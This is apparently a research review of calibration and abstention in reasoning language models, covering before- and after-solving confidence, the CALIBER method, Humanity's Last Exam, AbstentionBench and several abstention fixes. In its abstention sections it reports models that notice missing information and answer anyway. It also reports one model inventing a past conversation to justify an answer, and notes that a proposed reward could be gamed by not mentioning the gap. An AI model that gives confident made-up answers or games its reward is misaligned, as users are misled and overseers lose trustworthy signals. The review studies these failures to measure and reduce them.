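Let $x$ be the question, $z$ the trace, $\hat{y}$ the answer, and $c$ the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right. The two probabilities are

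$$p_{\text{before}} = P(c = 1 \mid x), \qquad p_{\text{after}} = P(c = 1 \mid x, z, \hat{y}).$$

Suppose a model attempts a question eight times and solves it in three of the runs. The best initial estimate is 3/8, or 0.375, and it is the same in every run because there is no answer to judge yet. The ideal final estimate is 1 in the three successful runs and 0 in the other five. These also average 0.375, which is an instance of a general rule:

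$$\mathbb{E}[\,p_{\text{after}} \mid x\,] = p_{\text{before}}.$$

Solving problems should raise a well-calibrated model's confidence in some answers and lower it in others, but leave its average confidence over many questions unchanged. If the average changes, the model's confidence was miscalibrated before solving, after solving, or both.

The final estimate can draw on more information, but models may also be biased towards their own work. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were consistently more confident in their own answers than in answers from the user. For some wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer came from the user and as high as 60% when it was the model's own.

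Reasoning models can solve a short task in a hidden trace before they state their "initial" confidence. Unless a study guards against this, both confidence estimates may come after an attempt, and comparing them will understate what solving adds. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, therefore set the thinking budget to zero in their single-step coding tests. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) instead checks responses for signs of solving, such as numbered steps and mathematical notation.

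### Facts, logic and mathematics

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, July 2026) compared models' confidence before and after solving a problem. It tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models with up to 32 billion parameters, using 1,800 samples in each of three domains. Kale first prompted each model to think briefly about the problem's complexity and what could go wrong, without solving it, and then give its confidence. A second prompt requested a solution, and a third requested the probability that the solution was right.

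| Model | Domain | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Facts | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Facts | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
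| Five open models, average | Facts | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Five open models, average | Logic | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Five open models, average | Mathematics | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

The final estimate was better in most settings, usually by a modest amount. Kale reports larger gains on mathematics than on facts, perhaps because a worked solution gives a model something to check. But the difference between subjects depends heavily on Claude, whose initial confidence on mathematics separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. GPT-5.4's AUROC on mathematics rose by only 0.03, and the open models gained slightly more on facts than on mathematics.

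Solving can also improve calibration more on obscure facts than on familiar ones. *Beyond Calibration*, Kale's October 2026 study of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, included 201 questions in Marathi about local events in India. On these questions, GPT-5.4's ECE fell from 0.421 before answering to 0.287 afterwards, and Claude's fell from 0.378 to 0.255. On TriviaQA, neither model's ECE changed by more than 0.01. Trying to recall an obscure fact may reveal a gap in knowledge that is not apparent from the question.

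### Claude's reversal on logic puzzles

The October study also contains a clear case where solving made calibration worse. On 400 puzzles from the RiddleBench benchmark, Claude's ECE rose from 0.341 before solving to 0.472 afterwards, its Brier score rose from 0.316 to 0.456, and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. The before and after 95% confidence intervals overlap for AUROC but not for ECE, so the evidence for worse calibration is stronger than the evidence for worse ranking. GPT-5.4's calibration improved on the same puzzles, with its ECE falling from 0.483 to 0.286.

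Kale suggests that long reasoning can create false certainty. The experiment is a weak test of that idea because it capped each response at 450 tokens. The cap may have cut off some solutions, in which case Claude was judging unfinished work.

The July figures also contradict the reversal, since they show Claude's ECE on logic falling from 0.34 to 0.27. The two studies are not independent. After rounding, 22 of their 24 ECE and AUROC values for GPT-5.4 and Claude are identical. The other two are ECEs on logic, and one of them is Claude's final ECE. Yet the papers describe different sets of questions. The July paper took its mathematics questions from GSM8K and two similar sets, while the October paper took them from Mathematics Stack Exchange. At least one of the papers therefore probably contains a reporting error. The October paper's Brier scores are consistent with the reversal, so it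 may be real, but the test needs to be repeated on new data.

Two annotators also sorted 200 wrong answers from the October study into three types of error. Average confidence was highest when the model had invented a fact, both before answering (0.837) and afterwards (0.758). The size of the change in confidence did not distinguish the three types.

### Coding tasks

On longer coding tasks, the final estimate has less of an advantage. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 tasks that each required substantial changes to existing software. For the initial estimate, a model could read the code but not run or change it. For the final estimate, another instance of the same model reviewed the finished changes.

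AUROC fell from before the attempt to after it for all three models, from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5, from 0.62 to 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro. None of these drops was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that plausible-looking code raises the reviewer's confidence. Because the reviewer saw the result but not the process that produced it, the test may also miss some of what a model learns by working on the problem.

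Asking the reviewer to look for bugs cut expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. Mei and colleagues found a similar benefit from critical prompts, but the bug-finding study also compared how much confidence fell on successes and failures. GPT's confidence fell by about the same amount on both, so the prompt only made it more cautious overall. Claude's fell by 0.16 on failures and 0.08 on successes, which suggests that it found some real faults, but the difference was not significant.

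Barkan and colleagues tracked the confidence of ten models through 499 multi-step coding tasks, which are too long for a reasoning model to solve in a hidden trace. Only four models had a significantly higher AUROC after submitting their work than after the first step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

### What the final estimate knows about one answer

A model can have a high AUROC for its final estimate without being able to judge individual answers. In the example of three successes in eight runs, a model could give 0.375 after every run and still have a good AUROC over a whole test, as long as it gave higher numbers on easier questions. The stricter test is to compare its confidence in right and wrong answers to the same question.

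Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, found that confidence often varied little between attempts at the same problem and did not reliably identify the best attempt. But the estimates made before and after solving were both useful for deciding which problems needed another try. A system that used them this way, and then had a separate step choose among the attempts without seeing the confidence values, raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on three benchmarks from 48.3% to 56.9%.

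*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) found that, across ten models and five datasets, confidence stated before answering was essentially uncorrelated with accuracy until the researchers fine-tuned the models to predict their own success.

### CALIBER

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (June 2026) trained models to write an initial confidence, then a trace and an answer, and then a final confidence, all in one response. An earlier method, from *Confidence Before Answering* (2026), trained only the confidence estimate that comes before the answer.

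During training, the model makes $N$ attempts at each question, with outcomes $c_1, \dots, c_N$. The target for the initial estimate is the success rate of the whole group, and the target for the final estimate is the outcome of that one attempt:

$$t^{\text{before}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j, \qquad t_i^{\text{after}} = c_i.$$

Each estimate $p$ earns a reward of $1 - (p - t)^2$, on top of rewards for a correct answer and for following the format. If three of eight attempts succeed, the initial target is 0.375 for all eight attempts, and the final target is 1 for the three right answers and 0 for the five wrong ones. (The experiments used 32 attempts per question.)

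The match between target and position matters most for the final estimate. With the group target, a right answer and a wrong answer to the same question would both have a target of 0.375, so the model would gain nothing by lowering its confidence when it noticed a mistake. The opposite mismatch does less damage. If the initial estimate $p$ had single outcomes as its targets, its average squared error in the example would be

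$$\frac{3(p-1)^2 + 5p^2}{8} = (p - 0.375)^2 + 0.234,$$

which is still lowest at 0.375. But the reward in each run would depend on whether that attempt happened to succeed. Using the group's success rate removes most of this noise.

The group target also tracks the model's ability as it changes, which an initial estimate may not do by itself. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven chat models on new facts. All seven then answered more questions correctly, but in six of them the AUROC of the judgement made before answering fell. The researchers measured this judgement from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of from stated confidence.

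Finlay and colleagues trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters on about 30,000 mathematics problems from the BigMathDigits dataset. When they trained on all the rewards at once, the initial confidence estimates collapsed to a few values, because the other rewards varied much more between attempts and dominated the learning signal. They therefore trained only the initial estimate for the first 400 of 500 steps in the smaller model and the first 100 in the larger one.

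The researchers compared CALIBER with correctness-only reinforcement learning, with simplified versions of four other calibration rewards that train a single estimate, and with a version of CALIBER that swapped the two targets. All the ECE values below are for stated confidence, and those for CALIBER and the swapped version use only the final estimate.

| Model | Test set | Correctness-only | Best single estimate | Swapped targets | CALIBER |
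|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | BigMathDigits | 0.211 | 0.059 | 0.024 | 0.028 |
| 7B | GPQA | 0.609 | 0.127 | 0.123 | 0.093 |
| 7B | TriviaQA | 0.317 | 0.121 | 0.128 | 0.082 |
| 7B | SimpleQA | 0.789 | 0.464 | 0.529 | 0.296 |
| 30B | BigMathDigits | 0.162 | 0.023 | 0.087 | 0.022 |
| 30B | GPQA | 0.400 | 0.090 | 0.143 | 0.025 |
| 30B | TriviaQA | 0.418 | 0.119 | 0.256 | 0.111 |
| 30B | SimpleQA | 0.942 | 0.374 | 0.536 | 0.399 |

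On held-out problems from BigMathDigits, CALIBER's ECE for the smaller model was half that of the best single-estimate method, and its accuracy stayed within two points of correctness-only training for both models. For the larger model, CALIBER nearly tied on ECE with a method that scored 0.023, but the comparison is misleading because that method gave almost constant confidence and had an AUROC of 0.508, compared with 0.797 for CALIBER. The researchers also used the same held-out problems to choose which checkpoint to report, so small differences on this set mean little.

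Outside mathematics, CALIBER had a lower ECE than every single-estimate method in five of six comparisons. However, one of those methods matched or beat its AUROC in all six, so CALIBER did not rank answers better. Calibration on SimpleQA remained poor, with an ECE of about 0.3 to 0.4 and an accuracy of 5%.

Swapping the targets raised ECE in all six comparisons outside mathematics. This supports using single outcomes for the final estimate, but it provides little evidence about the initial one, because the swap changed both targets and the test scored only the final estimate. The training schedules also differed, since the swapped version trained for 400 steps in its first stage and CALIBER's larger model trained for 100.

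Average confidence before and after solving shows what each model learned:

| Test set | Answers | 7B before | 7B after | 30B before | 30B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMathDigits | Right | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.936 | 0.868 |
| BigMathDigits | Wrong | 0.626 | 0.545 | 0.912 | 0.646 |
| TriviaQA | Right | 0.641 | 0.813 | 0.899 | 0.797 |
| TriviaQA | Wrong | 0.514 | 0.540 | 0.885 | 0.525 |
| SimpleQA | Right | 0.429 | 0.468 | 0.878 | 0.534 |
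| SimpleQA | Wrong | 0.372 | 0.339 | 0.876 | 0.443 |

Before attempting the mathematics problems, the smaller model was more confident about those it went on to solve than about those it didn't, by 0.16. After the attempts, the gap was 0.29. In one problem about the spread of flu, the model set up an equation, found that it had no whole-number solution, and answered 14 anyway. Its confidence dropped from 0.80 to 0.30.

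The larger model's initial confidence was around 0.9 on every test set, although its accuracy ranged from 5% to 82%, so matching the target to the position did not give it a useful estimate before solving. Finlay and colleagues suggest that CALIBER works better on unfamiliar questions because the initial estimate reflects how solvable the question is, so the final estimate can reflect confidence in the answer itself. That may be true of the smaller model, but the larger one's initial estimate contained almost no information about difficulty, so something else must explain most of its improvement.

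## Very hard and unanswerable questions

Calibration error tends to be largest on very hard questions, such as those in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built this benchmark with nearly 1,000 subject experts. It has 2,500 questions, each with one checkable answer. The model under test gives an answer and a stated confidence, and a second model checks the answer against the key.

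### Accuracy and confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

HLE uses a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error instead of ECE. It squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin before averaging:

$$\mathrm{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}.$$

Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so the RMS error is never smaller than the ECE for the same bins. Average confidence therefore can't be higher than accuracy plus the RMS error, and the same limit holds with ECE.

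When *Humanity's Last Exam* came out in January 2025, every model tested, including the early reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1, had an accuracy below 10% and a calibration error above 80%. On Scale Labs' leaderboard for the benchmark, with updates up to September 2026, the most accurate model has an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39%. The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives the model names for some of the leaderboard's scores as of May 2026. The last column below is the sum of accuracy and calibration error.

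| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Upper limit on average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79% | 87% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 83% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | 97% |

GLM 4.5, from 2025, has about the same accuracy as the first reasoning models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's accuracy is 38 points higher than GLM's, and its calibration error is 28 points lower. The higher accuracy is enough to explain the lower error, and Gemini's confidence may be higher than GLM's. GPT-5.4 Pro's error is 41 points lower than GLM's and its accuracy is 36 points higher, so lower confidence probably contributed a little.

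Some models' stated confidence is much lower. One unnamed entry on the leaderboard has an accuracy of 46.5%, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's, but a calibration error of 20%, compared with Gemini's 51%. Accuracy cannot account for that difference. The unnamed model's average confidence is at most 67%.

Such differences go back to 2025, when Han, Lee and colleagues noted in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* that these two reasoning models had significantly lower calibration errors than their predecessors. On the current Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) leaderboard, one entry with 20.3% accuracy has a calibration error of 34%, and another with 21.6% accuracy has a calibration error of 72%. Progress on HLE has therefore come mostly from more correct answers, while models of similar ability differ in how readily they state low confidence.

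HLE probably overstates how overconfident models are on expert questions in general. Its creators accepted a question for human review only if several leading models had failed it, which favours questions with a tempting wrong answer. Mistakes in the answer key also make justified confidence look like overconfidence. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, according to an earlier version of Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* article. The benchmark's team partly replicated this finding and now maintains a revised version of the benchmark.

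### Why abstention is a different test

Every HLE question has a right answer, so a model that gets 10% of them right can be well calibrated by giving each answer 10% confidence. Any definite answer to an unanswerable question is wrong, so it deserves zero confidence. The useful response is to abstain, for example by naming the missing information.

A well-calibrated model can still answer questions it should decline. Suppose a test has 80 answerable questions and 20 unanswerable ones. A model that answers all 100 with 80% confidence, and gets only the answerable ones right, has an ECE of zero. Abstention also depends on how low a model's confidence must be before it declines to answer, and this threshold can differ between two equally well-calibrated models.

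Unanswerable questions also differ from SimpleQA in why a model should be unsure. On SimpleQA, where distilled models said "I don't know" less often than chat models, the model couldn't recall the answer. Here the question itself is missing information, which a model can often notice by reading carefully, so one might expect reasoning to help.

Studies of abstention mostly report recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. A model could reach 100% recall by abstaining on every question, so studies also need to report either precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, or the rate of false abstention on answerable questions.

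### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. The researchers, at Meta, sorted the questions into six kinds:

| Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? |
| False premise | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? |
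| Stale information | What is the current audience score of a television series? |
| Subjective | Who is the most innovative inventor alive? |
| Underspecified context | A counsellor advised Betty and James. Which of them wants to study science? |
| Underspecified intent | When did "we" last miss the NCAA tournament? |

Another model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, judged whether each response was an abstention, counting caveats and requests for clarification as well as "I don't know". The judge agreed with human labels on 88% of about 150 responses from two chat models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, but the researchers did not check its agreement on responses from reasoning models. The judge's prompt also included the correct label for each question, which could have influenced its decisions.

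To measure the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the chat models from which their developers had made them:

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct (chat) | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (chat) | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| s1.1-32B | 0.80 | 0.43 |

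Recall fell by 20 percentage points in the first pair and 28 in the second. The 24% drop in the abstract is the average of the two, so it is also in percentage points. Relative to the chat models' recall, the loss was about 35%. Recall also fell on mathematics and science questions, the subjects reasoning training focuses on.

Part of the drop may come from the test procedure. The researchers let the reasoning models think for up to 4,000 tokens and then made them answer. For s1.1, they inserted the words "Final Answer:" after the reasoning trace, which encourages a definite answer. The chat models had no such cue.

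Both reasoning models were also fine-tuned on reasoning traces. OpenAI's o1, whose training included large-scale reinforcement learning, had a recall of 0.66, close to the 0.69 of the chat model GPT-4o. Although o1 and GPT-4o are not a matched pair, o1's result shows that a reasoning model can abstain about as often as a good chat model. Size made little difference among the Llama 3.1 models, which had recalls of 0.66, 0.64 and 0.68 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

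#### The effect of each training stage

Tülu 3 is a family of open models with a public checkpoint from each stage of training, which allows a cleaner test of what reinforcement learning does. Training starts with a pretrained Llama 3.1 model and adds supervised fine-tuning, then preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness, on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check.

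| Checkpoint | Recall, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Recall, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| After preference training | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 |

Preference training improved recall by about 10 points at both sizes. Reinforcement learning then reduced it by 1 or 2 points, far less than the loss in the two models fine-tuned on traces. The averages hide a sharp drop in the 8B model's recall on questions with underspecified context. This drop occurred during supervised fine-tuning, perhaps because the training data contained few such questions. Tülu's data also included training examples from CoCoNot, one of the benchmark's sources, so some of the gains on other kinds of question may come from practice on similar material.

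These results support the view that reasoning training can harm abstention, but most of the measured harm came from fine-tuning on reasoning traces. Tülu's reinforcement learning was a last step applied to a finished chat model. A longer run could do more damage because rewards can favour guessing.

#### Thinking budgets and instructions

Kirichenko and colleagues also cut off s1.1's reasoning traces after 512 to 4,096 tokens. Longer traces raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but recall did not improve on unanswerable versions of GSM8K problems and fell on another set of word problems. R1-Distill-Llama-70B followed a similar pattern on science and MMLU mathematics questions. On the two easier sets, it usually stopped thinking well before the limit, so changing the limit had little effect.

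Raising o1's reasoning effort had no consistent effect on recall. From low to high effort, recall fell from 0.96 to 0.95 on GSM8K and from 0.71 to 0.68 on MMLU mathematics. On GPQA, it rose from 0.63 at low effort to 0.78 at medium, then fell to 0.60 at high.

A system prompt raised recall in both chat and reasoning models without a significant loss of precision. It told the model to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient and to ask for clarification if a question was nonsensical, underspecified or based on a false assumption. The researchers consider the prompt useful in practice but doubt that it addresses an underlying inability to reason about uncertainty.

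### A ladder of unknown length

Kirichenko's group made unanswerable mathematics questions by deleting everything before the final sentence of existing problems. One of the resulting questions is how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down when it is 3 metres above the ground. The options, in metres per second, are $12\sqrt{2}$, $6\sqrt{2}$, $4\sqrt{2}$ and $1/(2\sqrt{2})$.

Let $L$ be the length of the ladder, $y$ the height of its top, and $x$ the distance from its base to the wall. Since $x^2 + y^2 = L^2$, the top slides down at a speed of

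$$\left|\frac{dy}{dt}\right| = \frac{x}{y}\,\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{\sqrt{L^2 - 9}}{3}\,\frac{dx}{dt}$$

when $y = 3$. The question gives neither $L$ nor the speed of the base, $dx/dt$, and every option is possible. With a 9-metre ladder, for example, the first factor is $2\sqrt{2}$, so base speeds of 6, 3, 2 and 1/8 metres per second give the four options in order.

s1.1 set up the right equation and remarked several times that the ladder's length was missing. It even considered that the user might have forgotten to include it. It then tried lengths of 5 and 6 metres, attempted to work backwards from the options, observed that it was going in circles, and answered $6\sqrt{2}$.

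s1.1 also made up answers to open-ended questions, where there was no list of four options to encourage a choice. Given only the question "How many bolts in total does it take?", it referred to an earlier conversation about the Golden Gate Bridge that had never taken place and answered 1,000,000.

### Reasoning models, chat models and people

In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (September 2026), Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues tested seven more recent reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen3, Olmo 3.1 and Phi-4-mini. They used 500 questions from AbstentionBench and 500 from QuestBench, whose questions are school mathematics problems with one necessary value removed. Their prompt warned that information might be missing and told the model to stop and abstain as soon as it noticed that something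 was.

Even with that warning, all the reasoning models did worse at abstaining on unanswerable questions than at answering the answerable ones. The chat versions did better at abstaining overall, due to four of the six pairs. The researchers attribute the difference to reasoning training. But their main statistical test compares the gap between answering and abstaining, which would also widen if reasoning training only improved answers to the answerable questions.

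The human comparison used 24 of the questions and the responses of 83 people who passed an attention check. People recognised unanswerable questions more reliably than any of the reasoning models did, and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones. The models' reasoning traces were at least as long for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones. But people had an easier task, since they saw examples first and then chose between two buttons marked "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", while the models had to abstain unprompted in free text.

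### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

The ladder trace is typical. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models needed at most about a quarter of the trace to identify the missing information, but then kept reasoning. When Kirichenko and colleagues had their judge read traces as well as final answers, the judge found more expressions of uncertainty. Precision also fell, so some of these expressions appeared on answerable questions. A trace that mentions missing information is therefore imperfect evidence that the model has recognised an unanswerable question.

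*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2025) tested five reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 competition mathematics problems that other researchers had altered, for example by deleting key information or adding impossible conditions. The prompt explicitly allowed "I don't know". When the models failed to abstain, they usually either invented the missing detail and gave an answer, or kept going over the problem until they reached the limit of 10,000 tokens.

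The researchers then interrupted the failed traces at many points and asked for an answer. In more than half of the cases where the model had run out of tokens, it correctly abstained at least once when interrupted. When the researchers asked why the question was unanswerable, the models usually gave the right explanation. This second test is less informative than it looks, because asking why reveals that the question has a flaw.

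They also trained a linear probe to separate answerable from unanswerable questions using the model's internal activations. By the end of the trace, its accuracy was above 80% for most models. The activations therefore contain information about answerability, but a probe cannot show that the model uses it.

Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, measured how often a model identifies a flaw in a question but answers anyway. On 404 unanswerable questions, Qwen3-4B's trace explicitly identified something missing or inconsistent in nearly four out of five cases, and in 42.7% of those cases the model still gave an unsupported answer. It failed to abstain on 53% of all the questions, which implies that more than half of its failures came after it had identified the flaw.

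This resembles the gap between stated confidence and the better estimates that probes can recover on factual questions, except that here the doubt is already in the text. A model's stated confidence depends heavily on the content of its trace, so asking the model how confident it is might reveal doubts that the final answer leaves out, though none of these studies tested this.

### What the fixes cost on answerable questions

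Liu and colleagues used their probe during generation. When the probe's output indicated that a question was probably unanswerable, they stopped the trace and added an instruction encouraging the model to abstain. They did not change the models' weights.

Li and Gu first tried a simpler approach, adding two sentences that told the model to answer if the information given was sufficient and to abstain if it was not. They then trained models to behave as if this instruction were always present. They trained on a single question, about the cost of a 36-minute payphone call charged at 20 cents a minute after the first 16 minutes. The rate $r$ for those first minutes is missing, so the cost in dollars, $16r + 4$, cannot be determined.

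In each of ten training steps, the model wrote 32 responses to this question without the instruction. A frozen copy of the model, which had the instruction, assigned probabilities to every next token in those responses. Training then moved the model's probabilities towards the copy's. The training required no correct answers or labels.

The two studies used different test questions, so the rows below show the effect of each fix but cannot be used to rank the methods.

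| Fix | Model | Abstention before | Abstention after | Answer accuracy before | Answer accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe and early stop | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 60.9% | 62.0% | 60.9% |
| Probe and early stop | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 74.3% | 70.4% | 68.0% |
| Probe and early stop | Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% | 65.0% |
| Two-sentence instruction | Qwen3-4B | 47.0% | 74.8% | 90.6% | 90.3% |
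| Two-sentence instruction | Qwen3-8B | 47.8% | 78.7% | 92.1% | 90.0% |
| One-example training | Qwen3-4B | 47.0% | 86.1% | 90.6% | 87.1% |
| One-example training | Qwen3-8B | 47.8% | 85.9% | 92.1% | 89.1% |

Adding two sentences of instruction to Qwen3-4B's prompt raised abstention by 28 points with almost no downside. Much of its original failure to abstain therefore came from how it interpreted the user's request. But instructions are not always enough, because the models in the other two studies often failed even when their prompts already allowed or encouraged abstention.

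One-example training raised abstention further but lowered accuracy by about 3 points. The share of cases where Qwen3-4B identified a flaw but answered anyway fell from 42.7% to 4.5%. A probe trained on the original model worked equally well on the trained model, which suggests that training made the model more likely to act on flaws but no better at detecting them. When Li and Gu restored the missing payphone rate in the training example and trained on that version, abstention did not improve.

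The choice of example affects how much answer accuracy falls and how often the model wrongly abstains. The payphone question gave the best overall result of the unanswerable mathematics questions tried. Two others, ranked mid-way among the researchers' candidates, raised Qwen3-4B's abstention rate to about 82% but lowered its answer accuracy to between 80% and 83%, and the model wrongly abstained on more than 6% of answerable questions.

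A later test did not confirm that the probe method does little harm on answerable questions. Tsvilodub and colleagues applied it to a newer 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, whose prompt already encouraged abstention. The share of correct abstentions stayed at 79%, and the model wrongly abstained on 33% of answerable questions. The comparison does not include the model's rate of false abstention without the method, so it is unknown how much of the 33% the method caused.

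#### Rewarding shorter traces

Tsvilodub and colleagues proposed a training reward that discourages a model from continuing after it has found a gap. Let $n$ be the number of sentences in the trace and $k$ the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. The reward is

$$r = 0.5 + 0.5\,a - 0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n},$$

where $a$ is 1 for a right answer to an answerable question or an abstention on an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. If a model notices the gap in sentence 10 and correctly abstains after 40 sentences, it earns 0.625. If it stops after 12 sentences, it earns about 0.92. When the trace never mentions missing information, the last term is zero, so a model could in principle avoid the penalty by keeping quiet about the gap. In practice, the models mostly shortened their traces.

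Across four models, traces became 44% shorter on average. Abstention recall rose by 0.175 according to the results section, or 14.7% according to the abstract, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by 0.03. The researchers compared this reward with one for correctness alone, which also counted a justified abstention as correct, and with another that added a simple length penalty. These are the average results for the 4-billion-parameter models on AbstentionBench:

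| Training reward | Abstention, subjective or false premise | Abstention, other kinds | Answer accuracy, subjective or false premise | Answer accuracy, other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Correctness and early stopping | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Correctness and length penalty | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Correctness only | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.69 |

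On these questions, rewarding correctness alone increased abstention more than the proposed reward did. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from including unanswerable questions in training and rewarding abstention on them. The early-stopping term shortens traces and helps preserve answer accuracy.

### When thinking improves abstention

Results from video questions show that thinking can help. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, August 2026) tested 16 models on 1,404 pairs of simulated physics scenes. Each pair has an answerable version and one that can't be answered because a wall hides the outcome, the video stops before a chaotic motion resolves, or the question makes no sense. The standard prompt did not mention abstention.

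With thinking on, Gemini 2.5 Flash's abstention recall was 4 to 13 points higher across the four datasets. In a separate average over three runs, recall rose from 34% to 49%, and false abstention stayed below 2%. Accuracy on the answerable videos fell slightly with thinking, from 65% to 63%.

Other model families did not show the same benefit:

| Model and setting | Answer accuracy | Abstention, standard prompt | Abstention, prompt allowing "I don't know" |
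|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 65% | 34% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 63% | 49% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reduced thinking | 72% | 30% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 30% | 83% |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 70% | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 66% | 29% | 74% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 64% | 12% | 66% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 70% | 10% | 57% |

The two Qwen3-VL models differ in training as well as in whether they think, so their comparison resembles the matched pairs in AbstentionBench. The Gemini and GPT-5 rows instead vary how much a model thinks. Pramono and colleagues conclude that the effect of thinking depends on how developers trained the model to reason. They suggest that rewarding fluent, committed answers without penalising speculation would suppress abstention. In about 24% of the cases where Qwen3-VL Thinking gave an unsupported answer, it had expressed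 doubt in its reasoning trace.

They also tested whether the internal signal that probes detect can affect behaviour. In the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, they found the direction in the activations that separates answerable from unanswerable videos, and added it while the model was responding to answerable ones. This raised abstention from 11% to 54% when the prompt allowed "I don't know", but only from 0% to 1% with the standard prompt.

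The prompt can reverse the apparent effect of reasoning. Qwen3-VL Thinking abstained 9 points less often than Qwen3-VL Instruct with the standard prompt, but 8 points more often when the prompt allowed "I don't know". With the latter prompt, it also wrongly abstained on 5.5% of answerable videos, compared with 2.8% for Instruct.

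## Confidence from token probabilities, repeated answers and trace length

A user can also estimate a reasoning model's confidence without asking for it, because token probabilities, the answers from repeated runs and the length of the trace all contain some information about whether an answer is right. Reasoning makes the probability of the final answer tokens much less useful. Agreement between runs stays informative, but the runs can agree because they all make the same mistake.

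### Computing the four signals

Suppose a model reads a question $x$, writes a trace $r$ of $T$ tokens, and gives an answer $y$ of $L$ tokens. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary $V$ and picks one.

For the answer-token probability, a researcher finds where the answer starts, reads off the probability of each of its tokens, and multiplies them:

$$P(y \mid x, r) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x, r).$$

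If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, multiplying them gives a confidence of 0.72. This method takes one run and almost no extra computation, but it requires access to the model's token probabilities.

A second method uses the whole trace. At each position $t$, the researcher computes the entropy of the next-token distribution $p_t$, which is zero if one token has all the probability and large if many tokens are plausible. The average over the trace is

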